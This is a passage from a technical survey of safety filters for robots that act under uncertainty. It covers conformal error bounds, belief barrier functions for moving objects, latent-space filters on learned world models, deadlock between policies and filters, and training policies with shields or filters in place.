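They find the limit on estimation error from recorded runs in which the true state is known. Each run's score is its largest estimation error at any sampling time. With 99 runs and a 5% risk limit, the filter takes the 95th smallest score as its error radius, q. In a new run of the same kind, the error then stays within q at every sampling time with probability at least 95%. Errors within a run need not be independent, because each run counts as one sample.

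The designer has to bound how fast the radius grows between sampling times. Suppose q is 1.2 metres, the error can grow by at most 0.5 metres per second, and samples are 0.2 seconds apart. The radius can then reach 1.3 metres, so the vehicle on the track has to keep its estimated position below 8.7 metres. The filter also needs a barrier function for the estimate, and this function has to work even for the worst errors within the radius. Jahanshahi and Chen compute one on a grid by working backwards from the unsafe states, a method that becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

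The 95% probability covers the entire run, so it doesn't have to be multiplied across time steps. But the margin stays the same however uncertain the current estimate is, whereas a belief barrier lets the vehicle go closer when its belief is narrow. The recorded runs must come from the same closed-loop system as the new run. As with conformal shields, the filter changes where the vehicle goes, so engineers would need to record runs with the filter in place.

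### Moving objects

So far the robot has been uncertain about its own position, but in traffic or under water it is often more uncertain about other moving objects. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) assumes that the robot knows its own state and uses samples to represent the belief about one moving object. The barrier condition includes the object's expected motion, so the robot starts to avoid the object early.

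The study compared three ways to summarise the safety margin over the samples: the value at risk, which is the margin that 90% of the belief exceeds; the average margin over the worst 10%; and the average margin over the whole belief. Each filter used a statistical lower bound on its measure to allow for sampling error. In the simulation, a robot had to pass an object without receiving new readings, and its belief about the object's position had three peaks.

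| Measure | 200 samples: success / collision / timeout | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 97 / 3 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 91 / 0 / 9 | 89 / 1 / 10 | 94 / 1 / 5 |
| Average of the whole belief | 46 / 54 / 0 | 30 / 70 / 0 | 28 / 72 / 0 |

Averaging over the whole belief hides small peaks, and it led to more collisions as the number of samples rose, probably because its allowance for sampling error, which had been preventing some collisions, shrinks with more samples. Averaging the worst 10% was about as safe as using the value at risk, but the robot was unable to finish in 5 to 10 runs out of 100.

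When the object moved 20% faster than the model predicted, the collision rate under the value-at-risk filter rose to 11 in 100. With a version designed to tolerate model error, it was one in 100. This version assumes that the model may underestimate the probability of danger by up to 9 percentage points, so under a 10% limit it allows a calculated risk of only 1%. This works if the designer can say in advance how wrong the model might be.

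In many places a robot doesn't even know how many objects there are. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, use particles whose weights add up to the expected number of objects instead of to 1. Let Λ be the total weight of the particles in the danger area around the robot. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the area is empty is e^(−Λ). A risk limit τ therefore becomes

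Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ))

With a 5% limit, the expected number of objects in the danger area can be at most 0.051. If 3,000 particles represent four objects, each particle has a weight of 4/3,000, so the filter can leave up to 38 particles in the danger area. It combines the margins of all the other particles into one smooth function, so the quadratic program usually has one constraint instead of thousands.

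New readings are a bigger problem here, because an object can appear from behind an obstruction. The filter works to a stricter limit, τ − ε, and Han and colleagues prove that the belief still meets the original limit after a reading if Λ rises by no more than ln(1 + ε/(1 − τ)). For a 5% limit tightened to 1%, the largest allowed rise is 0.041. This margin covers small corrections to the positions of known objects. But a confident detection of a new object in the danger area adds close to 1 to Λ, which is more than any choice of ε allows. The belief also has to return to the stricter limit before the next reading, and the controller doesn't enforce this.

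In one simulation, a robot had to keep four moving objects within a 50-degree field of view. It lost sight of an object in none of 100 runs with a 1% limit and in five with a 20% limit. A filter that used only the mean of the belief about each object failed in 49 runs, and one that used only the most heavily weighted particle failed in 31.

In three obstacle-avoidance tests, the belief filter collided in at most 1% of runs, compared with 19%, 24% and 64% for a filter that used only the current positions of the sensed points. Much of this difference may come simply from predicting motion rather than from keeping a full belief, because the second filter ignored the obstacles' speed. In the two tests with a goal, the belief filter was slower to reach it and ran out of time in 4% to 8% of runs.

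The researchers also ran the filter on an underwater robot in a tank, with a sonar that gave five readings a second. The robot avoided another robot approaching head-on, and it kept its distance from obstacles when an operator steered it towards them. So that the quadratic program would always produce a command in time, the researchers allowed it to violate the barrier condition at a heavy penalty. The proof of safety therefore applies only while the program meets the condition in full.

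## Filters on the learned latent state of a world model

A barrier function needs a state whose coordinates have a known meaning, and equations for how that state changes. Neither is available for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, because nobody can write down where every sweet is or how the bag will fold. A spill is still easy to see in a photograph, so engineers can instead train a world model on camera images and build the filter on its latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced these *latent safety filters*, and most later versions keep its construction.

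### From camera images to a safety value

The filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder turns each new image, together with the model's last prediction, into a latent state z. In the simplest test, z was a list of 544 numbers.
2. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state, z′, from z and an action.
3. A classifier gives each latent state a margin, ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. It learns from images labelled safe or failed.
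4. A safety value, V(z), estimates the worst margin still to come if the robot does its best to avoid failure. Reinforcement learning trains it on futures predicted by the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills.

The safety value satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

- E[V(z′)] is the average safety value over the next latent states that the model predicts after action a.
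- maxₐ picks the action with the highest average.
- The outer minimum keeps whichever is lower, the margin now or the best value available later.

Suppose the margins along the best available path are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. Their sum is positive, but V at the start is −0.2, the lowest margin, because the path passes through a failure. For training, the researchers use V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

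While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action. If that state's safety value is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action, which is the one with the highest safety value.

In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In an unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

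On a real robot arm, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those it spilled only one sweet. But the filter can prevent only outcomes its world model can predict. It worked on Skittles bags of other colours and failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value can all contain errors.

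The threshold isn't a risk limit either. Suppose a world model represented the crossing perfectly, with a margin of +1 for safe states and −1 for a collision. If the crossing is blocked with probability q, going has an average value of 1 − 2q. A threshold of 0 would allow any risk below 50%, and the block task's threshold of 0.4 would allow any risk below 30%. Limiting the risk to 2% would require a threshold of 0.96.

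### Why a latent vector is not a belief

A filter can add up the probabilities in a belief to get a risk, but it can't do this with the numbers in a latent vector. Although many world models predict a distribution over latent codes, a latent safety filter usually draws one sample and treats it as the state.

One fix is to measure uncertainty separately, with an *ensemble* of networks that all predict the next latent state. If they disagree, the prediction is probably unreliable. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement was a good measure of uncertainty about a single step, but not of the error that builds up over a long prediction. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift towards states that were common in training, where the networks agreed even though the real system had gone elsewhere. The evidence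 for this drift comes mainly from plots, and the paper presents the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding.

A latent state can also lack the variable on which safety depends. A Kalman filter designed to track a pan's temperature includes temperature in its state, so a poor thermometer results in a wide probability distribution over temperature. A world model trained on colour images may not represent temperature at all, in which case it doesn't represent uncertainty about temperature either.

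### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study two forms of this problem. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't show whether the system is violating the constraint now. In a *prediction gap*, they show a violation once it has happened but aren't enough to predict it.

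To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C, and an infrared camera can measure its temperature but a colour camera mostly can't. The proposed action was always to leave the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. A filter trained on colour and infrared images did so in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone failed in 17.

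The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate. A simulation in which a vehicle heats up inside a hot region suggests how this can happen. The colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves the region. With colour images alone, the fallback policy learned to stop inside the region, where no image ever shows a failure, but with infrared images as well, it learned to accelerate out.

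To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera shows spilled rice clearly but can't show what is in the bottle, while a touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of the contents. Here the filter used the world model to predict the next 16 steps of the policy's plan and took the highest failure probability over those steps. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the plans that caused one. The model that also used touch did so for only one plan.

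### Measuring what the observations reveal

Kim and colleagues propose *mutual information* as a test for estimation gaps. It measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. H(Y | X) is hard to calculate for images, so the researchers train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its average prediction loss instead. That loss can't be lower than the true entropy, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the observation. Dividing this bound by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. For comparison, one look at a crossing that is equally likely to be clear or blocked removes 39%.

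| Task and measure | Colour camera | Extra sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: uncertainty removed | 22.1% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Wax: accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Rice: uncertainty removed | 96.2% | 22.1% | 96.8% |
| Rice: accuracy | 99.4% | 83.8% | 99.5% |

Accuracy greatly overstates how well the colour camera performs on the wax task. If only 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but gives no information about which images are unsafe. The results for this task also come from only four test recordings, because the 40 recordings were split 80/10/10.

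The rice scores show no problem because this test concerns only the present. To find prediction gaps, the researchers give the world model three steps of history, let it predict 16 more without new observations, and check its safety labels. They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On rice, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch. An overall average can almost completely hide a prediction gap, because on the roughly 1% of samples where the two models disagreed, colour alone scored 0 and the model with touch scored 0.738.

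### Two remedies and their costs

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too, so the robot needs no infrared camera once deployed. With this training, the fallback policy learned to lift the pan, and did so in all 20 trials. The colour images still contained no more information about the temperature, so the filter intervened earlier than the one with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures.

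For the rice, they did not change the world model. They used conformal prediction on the 50 recorded spills to set the filter's threshold, aiming to accept at most 12% of spill-causing plans. The filter with touch could accept any plan with a predicted failure probability below 0.24, while the colour-only filter needed a threshold of 0.02.

| Bottle | Colour only: poured | Colour and touch: poured |
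|---|---|---|
| Full (should not pour) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours. Its error rates for harmless pours and spills add up to 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the filter that also uses touch and 1 for a filter that allows pours at random. Calibration therefore made the colour-only filter cautious without making it much better at recognising a full bottle. The guarantee holds only if future spills resemble the 50 used for calibration, which all came from one policy.

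### How much caution the latent state forces

The camera could not have shown the rice inside the bottle, but in other cases the image contains the hazard and the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how conservative this loss makes the filter. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter cannot distinguish them, and a filter that rarely accepts dangerous situations will reject both.

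They group similar pairs of latent state and action into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe action. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse all the safe actions in the same cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse without accepting a recorded unsafe one.

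The study compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball has to avoid the walls and one randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed are known, but only the camera shows the block. In the first design, a safety classifier reads the latent state of a frozen world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. Each filter had a conformal threshold set to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions.

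| Measure | Frozen world model | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that hit a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |

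The two scenes in each pair have the same ball and action but a different block position, which makes the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter failed to distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. It still met the 2% target because most unsafe actions involve walls, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block. A guarantee that averages over all hazards can hold even when the filter misses one type of hazard far more often than the others.

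With the separate encoder, the robot reached as many goals as with no filter, and wall collisions fell from 37% of runs to 6%. The other filters had fewer wall collisions, partly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels enter. The separate encoder also had a different network design, and the researchers trained each of the other two models only once. A classifier given the full true state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the separate encoder's 16.1%. So the refusal rate depends both on whether the information is there and on how easily a small classifier can use it. The advantage also disappears at looser settings, with all three filters refusing about 4% of safe actions when they may accept 20% of unsafe ones.

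The 2% is the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, not the probability that an accepted action is unsafe. In the recorded data, 16.8% of actions were unsafe. If the third filter accepted exactly 2% of those, about 0.5% of the actions it accepted would be unsafe. That figure would change for a policy that proposed unsafe actions more or less often.

### Allowing for errors in the world model

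World models can also predict physically impossible outcomes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a simulated car driving into an obstacle that the training data didn't cover. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, adds ensemble disagreement, u, to the latent state and replaces the margin with min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. Conformal prediction sets the limit u_max. The filter treats any prediction with disagreement above u_max as a failure and steers away from it.

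This fails when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement was no higher on the patch than elsewhere, and UNISafe let the car crash. In a more complicated task with a robot arm, UNISafe classed so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

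Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that ball. They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

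Their guarantee is weak over short runs. With the settings from their simulated arm task, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run. The method also reacts only to errors that show up in the latent state, so it can't detect an estimation gap, because predicted and observed colour images can match while the pan overheats.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train the safety value to be cautious. They replace the average over next latent states with the worst average in a set of alternative predictions. The set includes only predictions that are close to the model's own and lead to familiar latent states. Conformal thresholds determine what counts as close and familiar.

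They tested this on a simulated arm that slides one block onto another. In the first version of the task, the block's mass, friction and bounce varied and were hidden from the robot. The second version fixed these properties, so the remaining uncertainty came from the limited camera view and errors in the world model.

| Filter | Hidden physics varies: failed / succeeded | Physics fixed: failed / succeeded |
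|---|---|---|
| None | 54% / 44% | 56% / 43% |
| Average over predictions | 54% / 45% | 39% / 60% |
| Worst case in the set | 19% / 73% | 18% / 81% |
| Worst case, unfamiliar states allowed | 43% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The last row shows why the set needs both conditions. Without the second condition, training found impossible futures in which almost every action failed, and the resulting filter never let the robot finish the task. On a real arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, the worst-case filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

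### Changing the constraint while the robot runs

Each of these filters learns a single definition of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set the constraint later by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. The encoder turns the image into a latent state, z_c, and the safety value becomes V(z; z_c). The researchers train the filter with constraint images picked at random from the world model's data, so it learns to avoid many different outcomes.

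The margin is now the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and z_c. This comparison is unreliable with raw latent states because two images can be similar in ways that don't matter for safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network, the *failure projector*, to make similarity reflect the distance between objects. In a test with a simulated car, the filter classed 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it. A filter trained for one fixed constraint misclassified 4%.

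Conformal prediction sets a threshold for how similar a state may be to the forbidden image, and a user can change this threshold without retraining. When the researchers calibrated it for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. On a real arm sweeping chocolates across a table, the filter also detected a forbidden area between two others. Three separately trained filters missed that area.

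The method needs measured object positions to train the projector, and it works only for constraints like those in the world model's training images. A colour image also can't specify a constraint that it doesn't show, such as a maximum temperature for the wax.

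## Running policy and filter together: overrides, training and deadlock

A policy and a safety filter that each work well alone can still fail together. After an override, the belief update may use the action the policy proposed rather than the one the system executed. The two can also deadlock, with the policy repeatedly proposing actions that the filter blocks and the filter substituting actions that don't advance the task.

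### Updating the belief after an override

The prediction step has to use the action the robot executed, not the one the policy proposed. Take the robot in the row of four squares, three of which look alike. Suppose the policy proposes a move east, the filter substitutes a move west, and the robot doesn't see the goal. If moves west are as reliable as moves east, the probability that the robot is in the last square falls from 33% to 5%. An estimator that uses the proposed action raises it to 45%. If the same thing happens again, the correct probability is 0.5% and the estimator's is 74%. Neither observation reveals the error, because a robot that had moved east would often fail to see the goal too.

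Regular position readings limit this error but don't remove it. Suppose the vehicle on the straight track has a Kalman gain of 0.62, and the safety filter shortens every move by 1.5 metres. If the estimator uses the proposed moves, its estimate settles 0.9 metres too far forward, more than twice the belief's standard deviation of 0.39 metres. The safety filter would then keep the vehicle needlessly far from a wall ahead, but could let it back into an obstacle behind.

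One way to keep the proposed and executed actions the same is to remove blocked actions before the policy chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* does this with a *mask* over the list of actions. Masking is harder for a continuous command such as a speed, which filters usually correct after the policy chooses it.

An override can also be evidence about the state. If the filter uses only the policy's belief, a refusal adds no information. But suppose the filter at the crossing has a separate camera that is right 85% of the time, and the filter refuses whenever the camera shows "blocked". If the policy proposes going at an estimated danger of 3.4% and the filter refuses, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 17%. An estimator that ignores the refusal will keep the estimate too low, and the policy may propose the same action again.

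### Choosing the replacement action

A poor choice of fallback can trap the robot at the crossing. Suppose the policy chooses to go when the probability of a blockage is below 9.1%, where going breaks even on average, and chooses to look otherwise. The filter has a 2% risk limit and replaces any action it rejects with waiting. The table starts after two "clear" readings and assumes that every later reading is also "clear".

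| Probability of a blockage | Policy proposes | Robot executes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | go | wait |
| 7.9% | go | wait |
| 11.7% | look | look, reads "clear" |
| 3.0% | go | wait |
| 7.6% | go | wait |
| 11.4% | look | look, reads "clear" |
| 3.0% | go | wait |

The robot repeats this cycle forever and loses 1 at every step. No other sequence of readings would end the cycle, because the policy looks only when the danger is at least 9.1%, and one "clear" reading from there can't bring the danger below 2.5%.

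If the filter makes the robot look again instead, this third look has a 79% chance of reading "clear", in which case the danger falls to 1.5% and the filter lets the robot go. If the look reads "blocked", the danger rises to 33% and the policy itself chooses to look again. The robot now keeps looking until the filter lets it go.

A better policy doesn't necessarily avoid the trap. The policy that is optimal without a filter chooses to go when the danger is below 4.2%. If the fallback is to wait and every reading is "clear", the policy alternates between waiting and looking, and the danger after each look settles at 2.1%, just above the limit.

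### When the filter blocks information

Looking is harmless at the crossing, but many machines have to take a risk to get a reading. Suppose the robot could look only by edging into the road, which causes a collision 10% of the time if the crossing is blocked. The robot starts out giving a 50% chance that the crossing is blocked, so edging out carries a 5% risk, which is over a 2% limit. Waiting lowers the risk only to 3.3%, so the robot never gets its first reading. A single "clear" reading obtained without risk would lower the risk of edging out to 1.4% and let the robot continue.

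The same conflict explains why, in the Antenna task, a robot with a filter but no information-gathering controller reached its goal in 5% of runs, compared with 95% when it had both. The filter and the controller can still conflict, since the action that gathers the most information may lead towards the unsafe area. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* considers solving for safety and information gathering in one optimisation, which would remove the need for a separate way to resolve conflicts. The paper keeps them separate so that the filter's calculation stays simple and fast, and relies on monitoring the robot's progress to deal with conflicts.

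A filter can also interfere less if it accounts for future readings. In the vehicle–pedestrian test in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, the vehicle has to infer whether the other person is walking, at up to 2 metres per second across the scene, or riding a Segway at up to 8. A filter that considers only positions must allow for the Segway throughout. The belief-space filter computes a safety value for each combination of positions and belief. It allows for the worst movement by either type of person, walker or rider, if that type has a probability of at least 20%, and it predicts how the belief will change as the person moves. It can therefore permit an action now if later readings will give the vehicle enough information to respond safely.

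This saving depends on reliable inference. With a threshold of 20%, the filter stops preparing for a Segway rider when the probability of one is 19%, which would be far too much risk to ignore under a 2% limit. The paper therefore verifies and uses the filter only where inference is expected to be reliable.

### Causes of deadlock and their remedies

The right remedy depends on why the robot isn't making progress.

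| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy keeps proposing refused actions although a useful one is allowed | The crossing, with waiting as the fallback | Use a fallback that gathers information, or train the policy with the filter |
| The present belief makes every useful action too risky | Edging into the road to look | Add a safer way to sense, or let the filter count on future readings |
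| No action passes the filter | An aircraft that may be at either edge of a taxiway | Exclude such beliefs in advance, or provide a safe stop |
| The limit is below the lowest achievable risk | The crossing with a 1% limit | Change the sensor, the task or the limit |

A shield specified only to avoid bad states can let the system reach a dead end, where the shield has to block every action. A reach-avoid shield prevents this by also keeping the goal reachable. In Evade, a task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an agent must reach a door without meeting a faster robot that it often can't see. At one point the shield blocks moves south and east, and the agent scans the grid instead, which narrows down where the robot could be.

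Shields that use probabilities have no equivalent protection. Scarbro and colleagues find no general bound on the probability of reaching a state with no allowed action, so their guarantee for a whole run depends on assuming that such states don't occur.

### When the filtered problem is still a belief MDP

Training the policy with the filter running is a remedy for the override cycle. Let φ(b, a) be the action the robot executes when the policy proposes a under belief b. If the filter uses only b and a, the Bellman equation becomes

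V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, φ(b, a)) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, φ(b, a)) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after the executed action and reading o. The reward and the next belief still depend only on the current belief and the proposed action, so this is a belief MDP, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies to it. At the crossing, proposing to go at 3.4% is now worth exactly as much as waiting. Looking is worth more, so the policy learns to look, and it escapes the cycle even if the fallback is still to wait.

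The filter changes the value of information. When the estimated danger is exactly 2%, the robot may go, for an expected reward of 7.8. Just above 2%, it has to look first, and the expected reward drops to about 5.7. Suppose the estimate is 2%, and a weak reading with no reward penalty would move it to 1.9% or 2.1% with equal probability. Taking that reading lowers the expected reward by about 1, although without a filter such a reading never lowers it. A policy trained only for reward could therefore learn to stop measuring as soon as the estimate is within the limit.

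Some filters keep a memory, such as a record of the risk already taken, so the same proposal under the same belief can lead to different actions. Suppose a robot has to make two crossings, and its filter allows a total risk of 5%. If the robot makes the first crossing at a risk of 3.4%, it has 1.6% left and needs three "clear" readings before the second. If it makes the first at 1.5%, it has 3.5% left and needs only two.

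If the policy also sees the remaining budget, the belief and the budget together form the state of a new fully observed problem. A policy that sees only the set of allowed actions can avoid refusals, but it can't plan how much of the budget to save for later. A policy that sees neither has to infer the filter's memory from past overrides.

### Training with the filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not limit what a policy can learn. They assume that the controller observes the state and that the probability of failure must be zero. They also assume a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Every training run must start inside this set.

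Under these assumptions, no policy can cause a failure during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. The best policy it can find for the filtered problem, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best one is still available. It also makes every other policy behave safely, so none can do better.

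Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car on two tasks, with five training runs per method. A filter that simulated the fallback before allowing each action had no violations. A filter that relied on a learned safety value had some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

The argument also holds for an exact belief if the requirement is a per-moment limit and the filter can always keep the belief within an allowed set. The crossing meets this condition because the robot may always look or wait. A system whose sensor has Gaussian noise generally doesn't, since an unlucky reading can push the belief over the limit. If the belief is approximated with particles or a learned memory, errors can make the filter allow unsafe actions or refuse safe ones. The argument fails for a limit on total risk,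 which no filter can guarantee without changing some safe policies.

The theorem also compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. At the crossing, a 2% limit still lowers the best average reward from −2.6 to −3.6.

Learning can be slow even when the best policy is available. If the vehicle on the track may drive at no more than 1 metre per second, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 all lead to the same speed and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. The learner gets no signal that 2 is closer to an allowed speed than 5. They compare two ways to train with a filter that picks the closest safe action:

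- The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, then has to learn the filter's effect from experience.
- The learner can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. The gradient then vanishes in the direction that the filter corrects.

Both approaches have the same optimal value under mild assumptions, but aliasing did more harm in the second. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, and with a suitable penalty the second approach matched or outperformed the first in a range of tasks. The analysis assumes a known state. If the filter has memory that the policy can't observe, the policy can't predict every correction, and a large penalty could make it too cautious.

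The learning algorithm may need to record the proposed action rather than the executed one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that an algorithm such as PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, has to store the proposed action with the next state and reward that the executed action produced. An algorithm that can learn from other policies' data may store either action. If the policy acts on a belief instead of the state, PPO would store the old belief, the proposed action, the reward, and a new belief computed from the executed action.

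In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor learned to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. In the full version of the method, the filter corrected actions, the reward included a penalty for corrections, and every run started from a safe state. The quadrotor violated a constraint in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% without these changes. When both policies flew with the filter, the one trained with it scored 214 out of 250 and the other scored 200. The policy trained with the filter also flew more smoothly, because it did not keep choosing actions that the filter had to correct.

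On a real quadrotor, the policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for violations. A policy trained with only the penalty scored 312, so the filter added little to the final score in this test. Its main benefit was fewer violations during training.

In many tests of filters, researchers don't retrain the policy. Mootz and colleagues, for example, ran the same planner with each of their latent filters. The filters might have obstructed the planner less often if it had been trained with them.

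### Learning with a shield when the state is hidden

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* describes training several algorithms on six grid tasks, with and without a shield. The shield needs only the belief support, so the experiments don't assume a known state. In some versions, the policy also receives the belief support as an input.

The belief support helped the policy learn, but only the shield made exploration safe, and it often sped up learning too. In a maze with traps, an agent that chose actions at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so even random exploration gave the learning algorithm a reward to learn from.

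The shield helped less in Evade, where an agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it. Many of the collisions the shield prevents there are very unlikely, so an agent without it rarely collides when it takes those risks. The shield improved the trained agent's reward only slightly.

### Removing the filter after training

Engineers sometimes want to remove the filter after training, perhaps because it needs too much computing time or information that only a simulator can supply. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with a barrier-function filter and a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, so that the policy could later run without the filter. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts.

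| Training method | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not run | 91.9% |
| Neither | not run | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a policy trained without one. The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter, since adding the filter to training as well made a difference too small to distinguish on 1,000 layouts (success rates of 92.7% and 91.9%). With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%. But even the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

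The researchers then trained a humanoid robot with both parts and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when following its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the method couldn't do. In the simulator, the barrier function used the robot's true position, while the policy received noisy observations. This arrangement suits a filter that can't work from real sensor data, but the policy trains with a safeguard that it later loses.

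In the crossing example, suppose the simulator's filter can detect whether the crossing is blocked and overrides the robot's decision to go only when it is. The policy then learns to propose going at every step, because the filter prevents it from going at the wrong time, and it earns 5 on average. Without the filter, the same policy goes immediately and averages −45. To teach the policy the same caution as the original reward, each override would need a penalty of about 90, nearly as large as the penalty for a collision.

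The quadrotor results also depended on the size of the penalty.

| Training method | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The weight that gave the best return with the filter produced a policy that was almost useless without it. With a weight of 10 or more, the policy kept its average return without the filter, but the quadrotor still violated its constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place.

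Removing a filter gradually works much better than switching it off all at once. In the grid tasks, the researchers kept the shield on for the first 1,000 training episodes, then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks for one algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
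|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

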